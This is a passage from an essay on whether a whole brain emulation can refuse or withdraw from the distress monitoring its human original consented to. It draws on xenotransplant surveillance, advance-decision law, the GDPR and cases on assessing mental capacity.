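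If money and travel aren't the problem, she may object only to the research. Contorno and colleagues recommend that trial plans distinguish between leaving a study and ending medical or public health follow-up. She could then leave the study and still let her own doctor test her for infection.

If she refuses that as well, the Hastings recommendations would let her go. She should already have an information sheet listing symptoms to watch for and whom to call. If she later developed a strange fever, most American states would require her doctor to report a disease that might endanger the public. The health department could then trace her contacts and, if necessary, isolate her. The advisory committee thought force would rarely be needed, because people tend to cooperate once they know they have been exposed to something dangerous.

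Spillman and Sade mention a harsher option, in which anyone who leaves the trial must have the organ removed. Removal would probably kill a patient with a pig heart and, they admit, might not clear the infection.

### Ulysses contracts for brain implants

Spillman and Sade also suggest Ulysses contracts for people who receive brain–computer interfaces, implants that connect the brain to a machine and can restore movement or speech. Before the operation, the patient would agree to let doctors remove the implant when the trial ended, even if the patient later wanted to keep it. Spillman and Sade explicitly decline to extend lifelong surveillance to people with these implants, although the implants sound closer to Ana's case than a pig kidney does.

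Spillman and Sade worry that an implant may change the person who has it. They cite research by Tubig and Gilbert, who interviewed people about losing their devices. One person described the loss as the trauma of losing their identity again. Spillman and Sade would therefore have the patient make the decision before the implant could influence it.

The article is an opinion piece with no new data, so it rests on its argument, which is only partly convincing. In one of its examples, a brain stimulator made a patient with Parkinson's disease manic. If the mania left him unable to weigh the decision, his earlier instruction to remove or switch off the device would work like a psychiatric directive.

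The end of a trial is different because the patient may be thinking clearly. Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, had an implant that read her brain activity and warned her of seizures. She came to regard it as part of herself. When the company ran out of money, she had the device removed, although she had wanted to keep it. A Ulysses contract would have committed her to removal before she knew what living with the device was like. Spillman and Sade accept that the final decision should ordinarily stay with the patient, because the law protects people from unwanted interference with their bodies. They make an exception because the implant might have changed the patient, but a changed person can still be competent.

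Leggett's case also shows that a person may value having her brain monitored. Ana's emulation might come to depend on its monitor in the same way, and it would then need a promise from the independent body not to stop the monitoring.

### When the monitoring protects only the person monitored

The case for binding pig-organ recipients to lifelong monitoring is that they could infect other people. The patient gains a kidney while others who haven't agreed to it bear part of the risk, so it seems fair to ask the patient to accept monitoring in return. But if Ana's emulation refuses monitoring and then suffers unnoticed, the harm falls on the emulation itself, not on other people.

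The argument for an irrevocable agreement is much weaker when there is no danger to others. A man with a family history of bowel cancer can refuse a colonoscopy, even though it might save his life. Reclassifying the monitoring as care rather than research wouldn't justify making it irrevocable, because competent patients can refuse care too. If Maschke and colleagues would let a kidney recipient withdraw when strangers might be at risk, there is even less reason to hold an emulation to monitoring meant for its own good.

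The advice to wait for symptoms works better for an emulation than for a kidney recipient in one respect. If a kidney recipient stops being monitored, the delay in finding an infection may harm other people, whereas an emulation that refuses monitoring bears the risk itself. But this holds only if the operator can't block its calls for help.

The critics' objection that recipients don't lose capacity applies fully to an emulation that calmly refuses. Their practical objection is that a signature doesn't guarantee compliance. A kidney recipient, for example, can avoid monitoring by moving house without telling the hospital. This objection doesn't apply to Ana's emulation, because a program can read its memory without its cooperation. Continuing against its will might look less like force than taking a patient's blood does, because nobody has to hold it down. It would still be an intrusion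 that the emulation had refused and could not resist.

Spillman and Sade's argument about disclosure still applies when an emulation is monitored. If the company or the independent body intends to keep monitoring the emulation even if it objects, Ana should know before she signs, because she might prefer not to be scanned. But telling her wouldn't make the rule fair to the emulation. The company can make monitoring a condition of the scan, as a hospital can for a transplant, but only Ana can refuse that offer. The emulation is more like the baby with the pig heart, who finds out about the conditions after someone else has accepted them.

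Chwang's view doesn't help the company much either. He argues that people can waive their own right to withdraw, so Ana's waiver would not bind the emulation if it is a new person. If the emulation is Ana, the waiver might bind her in principle, but Schaefer and Wertheimer's reasons for the right apply especially strongly to her, because she knows even less than a transplant patient about what she is agreeing to.

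Denner's argument partly applies to emulations. The operator has to check the computer for faults to keep the emulation running, just as doctors have to check a transplant patient's drug levels. The emulation can't reasonably expect to keep running while refusing every check on the hardware. But a computer can run without anyone calculating a distress score, so this argument doesn't justify welfare monitoring. An operator might be tempted to describe all monitoring as maintenance, much as Denner treats infection surveillance as part of ordinary transplant care.

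Even compulsory infection testing needs safeguards against false alarms. Hawthorne and colleagues warn that pig cells circulating in a patient's blood can cause a false positive on a retrovirus test. They want a reference laboratory to confirm the result, so that nobody isolates or treats a patient unnecessarily. No laboratory could confirm an emulation's distress score in this way, which is a further reason to let emulations refuse to be scored.

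Other people's interests could still matter. The emulation's data might reveal a fault that also affected other emulations made with the same scanner. That would be a good reason to ask for its help, but an emulation that refuses doesn't cause the others' suffering, just as a patient who declines to join a study doesn't cause the disease in others whom the study might help. An emulation might also be dangerous to people outside, but Ana's clause covers monitoring for distress, not for dangerous plans.

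Copying comes closest to the problem with pig organs. Suppose Ana's emulation refuses monitoring and then wants to make a hundred copies of itself. If a fault in the scan is causing it hidden pain, each copy will probably have the same fault, and none of the copies has agreed to that risk. A regulator could reasonably forbid the copying until someone had checked for the fault. The emulation could still decline the check, but then it could not make the copies.

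## When could the emulation withdraw the consent?

Unless Ana validly waived the right to withdraw, someone has to decide what counts as withdrawing her consent and who can do it. No law settles either question for emulations. English law on refusing treatment in advance and European law on personal data both have detailed withdrawal rules that are useful models, though lawmakers wrote them for human beings.

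### Two legal models

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, an adult with capacity can refuse a particular treatment in advance. If the treatment would keep them alive, the refusal must be written and witnessed. They can withdraw it just by saying so while they still have capacity. Often they don't need to, because the refusal has no effect while they can decide about the treatment themselves.

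The position is less clear once the person has lost capacity. An advance refusal also becomes invalid if they have done anything else "clearly inconsistent with the advance decision remaining his fixed decision". Christie (2019), in *Advance decisions, dementia and subsequent inconsistent behaviour*, points out that the other ways of cancelling a refusal require capacity, but the wording of this one leaves open whether it does too.

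*Advance Decisions* (Ruck Keene, 2026) explains that judges have since partly settled the question. In *Re PW*, a 2021 case about a Jehovah's Witness, Mr Justice Poole held that words or actions can cancel a refusal of treatment even after the person has lost capacity. They must be clearly inconsistent with the refusal, but someone who keeps wavering may no longer have a "fixed" decision. In an earlier case, another judge thought that a patient's brief, occasional statements that she would accept treatment would not be enough.

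Ruck Keene adds that nobody can prevent this with a binding instruction to ignore their later behaviour. A woman with severe anorexia had written such an instruction, and in 2012 a judge indicated that it would have been invalid. A court could strike out that instruction and keep the rest of the document. If the same rule applied to Ana, adding "even if my emulation objects" wouldn't make her clause self-binding.

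These rules cover refusals, whereas Ana's clause gives permission. A proposal by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, is closer to her case. It would let people consent in advance to a confinement that would otherwise deprive them of their liberty. The consent would not apply if the person's later actions clearly indicated that others should not rely on it. So here too, a protest could count even if the person had lost capacity.

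The other model is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people withdraw their consent to the use of their personal data at any time. The EDPB (2026), a board of European data protection regulators, explains that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and that the organisation must then stop using the data.

Ana gives her consent with one signature, so by this standard her emulation should be able to withdraw it with one message. That is much simpler than the Dutch procedure for withdrawing a psychiatric directive. The message should go straight to the independent body, because the operator might delay it.

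The GDPR's rule on withdrawal does not mention capacity. This makes sense for a newsletter, since someone who unsubscribes while confused loses very little, but an emulation that withdraws from monitoring while in agony could lose its only way of alerting others. The independent body could combine the two models by accepting a one-line message as a withdrawal and assessing the emulation's capacity only if there is a specific reason to doubt it.

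### A calm refusal

In case (a), the emulation calmly objects a week after waking and gives its reasons. Ana's signature doesn't override that refusal, whether or not the emulation is Ana. Under the English model, the emulation wouldn't have to withdraw her consent, because her document would have no effect while the emulation could decide for itself.

A defender of the monitoring could reply that nobody knows how to recognise incapacity in an emulation. We presume that human adults have capacity because we have long experience of them and of what goes wrong with them. A faulty scan might cause a problem that no human illness does. The emulation might discuss pain sensibly without grasping that it could be the one in pain, a failure also seen in mania. On this view, a week of sensible conversation proves little, and monitoring is the best way to find the fault.

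This is a serious worry about the first emulations, but if the mere possibility of an unknown fault cancelled a refusal, no emulation could refuse anything, including having its memory edited. O'Keeffe and Donnelly (2024), in *Informed consent for capacity assessment*, favour a better approach, which they take from Isabel Astrachan and colleagues. Assessors presume that a person has capacity until there is enough evidence to make this uncertain. They then suspend the presumption while they investigate, without assuming that the person lacks capacity. A known defect in the scanner that copied Ana, or contradictory answers from the emulation, would justify an investigation, but the fact that it is an emulation would not.

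There might also be doubt about whether the refusal is the emulation's own. The Court of Protection's *Hywel Dda University Health Board v P & Anor* (2024) concerned an autistic woman of nearly 19 who lived with her mother. She had once told a psychologist that she would like to live somewhere else, but the only place she could think of was hospital, because she had never stayed anywhere else. The family then began to turn professionals away, and she became hostile to the professionals. The judge accepted evidence that the mother had influenced her. The health board wanted to move her from home for assessment, but the judge ordered only that the mother let the assessors in.

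An operator controls an emulation's surroundings more than any parent controls a child's. Before acting on a refusal, the independent body should therefore talk to the emulation through a channel that the operator can't read or alter. This doesn't require reading any neural states. If the emulation repeats its refusal in private, the monitoring should stop.

The body should also ask what the emulation would want if it later stopped answering messages. The emulation might refuse continuous monitoring but agree to an alarm that switches on after a day of silence. Its answer would be its own advance directive, better informed than Ana's because the emulation has lived under monitoring for a week.

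### A refusal in severe distress

In case (b), the emulation objects while the monitor is registering severe distress. Suffering alone doesn't show that it has lost capacity. *Empowering the voiceless. Disorders of consciousness, neuroimaging and supported decision-making*, a 2022 paper on patients with severely impaired consciousness, notes that most people with major depression reportedly have the capacity to decide on their treatment.

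Courts have been cautious about using brain measurements to judge capacity. McWilliams, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *The Use of Neuroscience and Psychological Measurement in England's Court of Protection*, read 408 judgments of the court, which decides disputes about whether people can make their own decisions. Brain scans and recordings of electrical activity came up 21 times, but only to help with diagnosis, never to show that someone was unable to make a decision.

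A pattern may be common among people who lack capacity without showing that a particular person lacks it. As an invented example, suppose 100 distressed emulations object to monitoring, and ten of them have lost capacity. A warning pattern appears in nine of those ten, but also in 18 of the other 90. Two-thirds of the 27 emulations with the pattern can therefore still decide for themselves. Even a fairly good test can be wrong about most of the emulations it flags.

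Using the disputed monitoring to judge the emulation's objection would also be circular. Suppose the independent body keeps taking readings after the emulation objects, and the readings suggest that the emulation can't think clearly. The body concludes that the objection doesn't count, so Ana's consent is still in force and the body was entitled to take the readings. But it needed that entitlement before it could take them.

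Readings taken before the objection avoid this problem because the emulation had not yet withdrawn consent. They might give the body a reason to check the emulation's capacity, but they couldn't settle whether it has capacity, for the same reasons that courts are cautious about brain measurements.

A similar problem arises with humans. In the Welsh case, the local authority would not assess the young woman's care needs because she had refused. A social worker believed she had the capacity to refuse, but nobody had formally assessed her capacity. The judge called this an "unhelpful circularity". An untested belief that she had capacity was holding up assessments she might need, whereas in Ana's case an untested belief that the emulation lacks capacity could keep the monitoring going.

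O'Keeffe and Donnelly argue that a capacity assessment is itself an intervention, and that assessors should normally ask for consent to it. They compare the assessment to opening a person's "cognitive bonnet", which an emulation's monitors could do almost literally. They also say refusing an assessment is not in itself evidence of incapacity. Someone who wants their decision respected has an obvious reason to avoid a test that could take the decision away from them.

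### Ways out of the circle

The simplest solution is to talk to the emulation. An assessor could ask what the monitor reads, why Ana wanted it and what might happen without it. If the emulation answers, "I may end up in pain that nobody notices, and I would still rather have that than another hour of this," it is weighing the choice, even if its distress score is high. If it demands that the monitoring stop and a minute later begs to know why nobody is watching over it, there is more reason to doubt that it is weighing the choice.

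The emulation might refuse to talk, or be unable to. O'Keeffe and Donnelly describe a prisoner who stopped eating and almost stopped speaking. A judge found that he lacked capacity, based on his psychiatrist's observations and his mother's statement that he had completely changed. Ana's sister could give similar evidence, although she knew Ana rather than the emulation. In an Irish case, the judge had 20 months of evidence about how a young man with bipolar disorder behaved, but an emulation that woke a week ago has no comparable record.

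If the emulation can think but can no longer speak, assessors might be able to read its answers from its neural states. *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* argues that assessors could, in principle, test the capacity of some unresponsive patients by asking them questions and reading their replies from a brain scan. This method requires the patient's cooperation, so it does not show that anyone could detect incapacity by monitoring a mind that was not trying to answer.

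The assessor should be independent of the operator and the body that runs the monitoring, because people who believe in monitoring may be inclined to see a refusal as a symptom. The assessor should also form an opinion before seeing the distress score, so that it doesn't influence how they interpret the conversation. Gergel and Owen report that assessors who use a structured method agree closely about patients' capacity in settings where mania is common. Nobody knows whether they would agree about emulations' capacity.

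Another option is to continue the monitoring briefly while the assessment takes place. In English law, section 48 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* similarly lets the court make an interim order if there is "reason to believe" that a person lacks capacity and if making the order without delay is in their best interests. This standard is lower than the one for a final decision, but the evidence in the Welsh case still did not meet it.

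A short period of monitoring avoids the circularity only if the permission for it comes from somewhere other than the disputed readings. The best source would be the emulation itself. While calm, it could agree that if it ever objects in severe distress, the body may read its distress score for one more day. Ana's agreement to such a period would carry less weight, since she didn't know what monitoring was like. In either case, the period should end automatically, and the body should not be able to use that day's readings to extend it, because repeated extensions could make a temporary measure permanent.

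If the assessor finds that the emulation has lost capacity, its protests might still matter. If *Re PW* were followed, one outburst would not cancel Ana's clause, but pleading in every crisis for the monitoring to stop might. In English law, when an advance refusal becomes invalid and the patient can't decide, others must decide in the patient's best interests, taking the earlier wishes into account. If the same approach applied here, the monitoring might continue because it was best for the emulation now, but Ana's signature would no longer be enough to justify it.

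### A fortnight that lasts almost four years

Any delay lasts longer for an emulation that runs faster than a human brain. Bostrom and Shulman hold that the time a mind experiences is proportional to the speed of the computation. At 100 times normal speed, an emulation would experience a 14-day wait for an assessment as 1,400 days, or about 3.8 years. In the Welsh case, the judge set the next hearing for eight days after the judgment, which is quick for a court, but the same emulation would experience that wait as more than two years.

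The assessor would have to finish in just over 14 minutes to keep the delay to one subjective day. Even talking would be difficult, because a ten-second pause by the assessor would last nearly 17 minutes for the emulation.

The operator could slow the emulation to human speed until the assessor had finished, but the emulation might still experience a fortnight of agony. Pausing it would prevent any suffering during the wait and leave nothing new to monitor. But Ana's clause doesn't authorise a pause, and an operator could use one to silence an emulation that had just objected. The emulation should decide in advance whether it would accept a pause, and the independent body should have the power to end the pause.

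Deadlines should therefore be set in subjective time, with a separate limit in calendar time in case the emulation runs slowly or is paused. At a tenth of normal speed, 14 calendar days of monitoring would cover only 1.4 subjective days, which might be too short to show whether the distress was temporary.

Expiry dates need similar care, because a clause that lasted one calendar year would bind an emulation running at 100 times normal speed for a subjective century. Permission can also expire when it is most needed. Ruck Keene describes a man with motor neurone disease who refused life support in advance, when he could communicate only by moving his eyes. The form had a "valid until" date, which was only days away by the time doubts about the refusal reached a court. He appeared to have lost the ability to communicate, so he could not have made a new refusal. The judge found that a professional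 had filled in the date without discussing it with him, and that the refusal had no time limit. If the emulation has agreed to an alarm until a certain date, the agreement should specify what happens if that date arrives during a crisis.

### When two copies disagree

In case (c), one copy of Ana wants the monitoring to stop and the other wants it to continue. The simplest rule is to let each copy decide for itself, since the monitoring body can read one without reading the other.

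Letting each copy decide only for itself is better than the alternatives. If either copy could end the monitoring for both, a copy that wanted the protection could lose it because of the other's choice. If either could keep the monitoring going for both, one copy's consent would expose the other's mind. An operator could easily rig a majority vote by making three more copies of the one that agreed, which would outvote the other by four to one.

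However, letting each copy decide separately doesn't fully protect the one that refuses. The two share all their memories from before the copying, so a detailed reading of one could reveal the other's secrets. Shortly after the split, it might also be a good guide to what the other was thinking. Similarly, one identical twin's genetic test can reveal a great deal about the other. We don't usually let one twin forbid the other to take a test, but it would be considerate not to publish the result.

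Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related digital minds may share rights and responsibilities, for example over intellectual property or a reputation. They compare this to holding a person responsible today for what they did years ago. They don't discuss monitoring or say how to settle disputes, but the idea could apply to the two copies' common past. Each copy could control access to its own present states, while access to memories from before the split would require both to agree. The monitoring body could still calculate a distress score for the willing copy, as long as it didn't record what the copy remembered.

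If the results revealed a painful fault in the original scan, the body should offer to tell the copy that refused monitoring, so that it could reconsider. A copy made after the emulation withdrew consent would remember withdrawing it, so monitoring should stay off unless that copy chose to turn it on.

### Asking an earlier version of Ana

Bostrom and Shulman suggest resolving disagreements in a more unusual way, by letting saved earlier versions of a mind veto later changes to it. This is partly to guard against changes that the mind would then be unwilling to reverse. For example, if an operator edited Ana's emulation so that it no longer cared about privacy, the edited version would probably be content to stay that way, but a version saved before the edit could look at the result and object.

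Requiring an earlier version's approval is a sensible check on deliberate editing, but it shouldn't apply to every change of mind. A 40-year-old doesn't need her 20-year-old self's approval to leave a religion or a marriage. Likewise, an emulation that has come to hate being monitored doesn't need approval from an earlier version that has never been monitored, because that version lacks the experience that changed the later one's mind.

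Starting a fresh emulation from Ana's original scan and asking what she meant could clear up an ambiguity. It might remember, for instance, that she took "monitoring" to mean a simple alarm, or that she never thought about a refusal. But it would be answering as an emulation that had just woken up, perhaps frightened and with a dispute to settle, rather than as Ana on the day she signed. If it supported the monitoring, that would be evidence of what Ana had wanted, but it would not give the fresh emulation authority over one that had been running for a year.

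The fresh emulation would also have interests of its own. The people who woke it should tell it at once where it is and why, and ask whether it is willing to help. They couldn't assume that it agreed to monitoring, because they woke it to ask that. And they couldn't simply delete it once it had replied. Some people might regard deletion after an hour as no worse than forgetting an hour, because another emulation of Ana would still be running, but others would regard it as killing someone. The operator should therefore let it continue if it wants to, or at least pause and store it with its agreement.

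Asking Ana before she dies would be far better, because nobody would have to wake another mind to learn her answers. A recorded interview could cover what she means by monitoring, what she fears, and what she would want if her emulation objected.

### What happens to the readings already taken

Withdrawing consent stops future readings, but it doesn't make earlier ones wrongful. *Your right to withdraw your consent (Article 7(3))*, a guide from the European privacy group noyb, explains that under the GDPR, anything an organisation did with the data before consent was withdrawn remains lawful.

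Withdrawing consent can also require deleting data already collected. The European Commission's *What if somebody withdraws their consent* gives the example of a newsletter whose publisher records which articles a subscriber reads. If the subscriber withdraws consent, the publisher must delete the data collected for the newsletter, including any profile built from it. Similarly, Ana's emulation could ask the body to delete the recordings of its neural states and the baseline that engineers calculated from them. It should know that if it later wanted monitoring again, a distress score would be less reliable without a baseline.

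Withdrawing consent cannot undo some uses of the data. *When withdrawal cannot be effectively exercised*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes a woman who withdrew permission for her employer to use her picture. The employer removed it from the internet within 24 hours, but thousands of printed brochures had already gone out. Similarly, if engineers had used the emulation's recordings to train a distress detector for other emulations, deleting the recordings would not remove what the detector had learned from them. The body should therefore ask for separate consent before using recordings to train a detector.

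Some recordings may also be worth keeping because they could be the only evidence that an operator mistreated the emulation, and the operator could pressure the emulation to demand their deletion. An independent archive could seal them for a fixed period and open them only with the emulation's agreement or a court order. Complete saved states need stricter control because someone could use them to start another copy. The emulation might want the monitoring body to destroy them for that reason, or to keep one as a backup.

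If the monitoring body takes readings after a valid withdrawal, it does so without permission. It should delete them unless the emulation wants them as evidence, and perhaps pay compensation. Ruck Keene mentions Brenda Grant, whom a hospital kept alive with artificial feeding for 22 months despite her advance refusal. The hospital trust paid her family £45,000. Compensation can't undo such a wrong, but the prospect of paying it gives an organisation a reason to check whether it still has permission.

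### Monitoring without consent

Withdrawal removes consent as a justification for the monitoring, but there may be others. noyb notes that a company may continue to use data after someone withdraws consent if it has another legal basis, such as a legal obligation. If the independent body has another basis for monitoring, it should say so before the emulation decides whether to withdraw. Otherwise, the emulation will wrongly think that withdrawing consent would end the monitoring.

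The most plausible ground is protection from abuse. The protective services that Bostrom and Shulman suggest could look for people who imprison, mistreat or secretly copy digital minds inside private computers. These services wouldn't rely on anything Ana had signed, and they would also protect emulations whose signers had forbidden all monitoring.

Protection from abuse doesn't justify reading every emulation's mind all the time. Social workers can investigate a suspicion that someone is abusing an adult, but they can't install a camera in the home of every adult who might be unhappy. A protective service for emulations could start by examining the operator's records of edits, copies and pauses, and by speaking to the emulation in private. It would need a stronger reason to read neural states against a competent refusal, such as evidence that the operator was controlling what the emulation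 said. If the emulation could not communicate, a brief reading would be easier to justify, since there would be no current refusal to override.

The service could use Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspector, which looks for crimes and then deletes what it recorded. They suggest publishing its source code so that everyone involved could check how it works. The inspector could detect whether someone was torturing an emulation without revealing anything else about the emulation's thoughts.

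This would prevent leaks, but it would still be an intrusion. A stranger who reads your diary and then forgets it has still read it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI able to model a person's inner thoughts in detail might violate privacy "merely by thinking". The inspector's answers could also reveal a great deal if officials were free to choose the questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities, so the service should fix the question in advance and limit how often the inspector can answer it.

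Forgetting also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the inspector wrongly reported abuse, it would not remember what led it to that conclusion. The service could send a second inspector, but that would be another intrusion, and the emulation's state might have changed by then. Keeping a sealed copy of the relevant readings would make an appeal possible, but it would also preserve some of the private information that the inspector was supposed to forget.

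An emulation may also suffer without being a victim of any crime, for example from grief or from pain caused by a fault that nobody knew about. An inspector that looked only for crimes would miss this suffering, but looking for distress would raise the original problem again. If the emulation knows about the pain, can decide for itself and is free from the operator's control, a protective service can offer to repair the fault or resume the monitoring. The service has no more justification for insisting on either than a doctor has for treating a competent patient who refuses.
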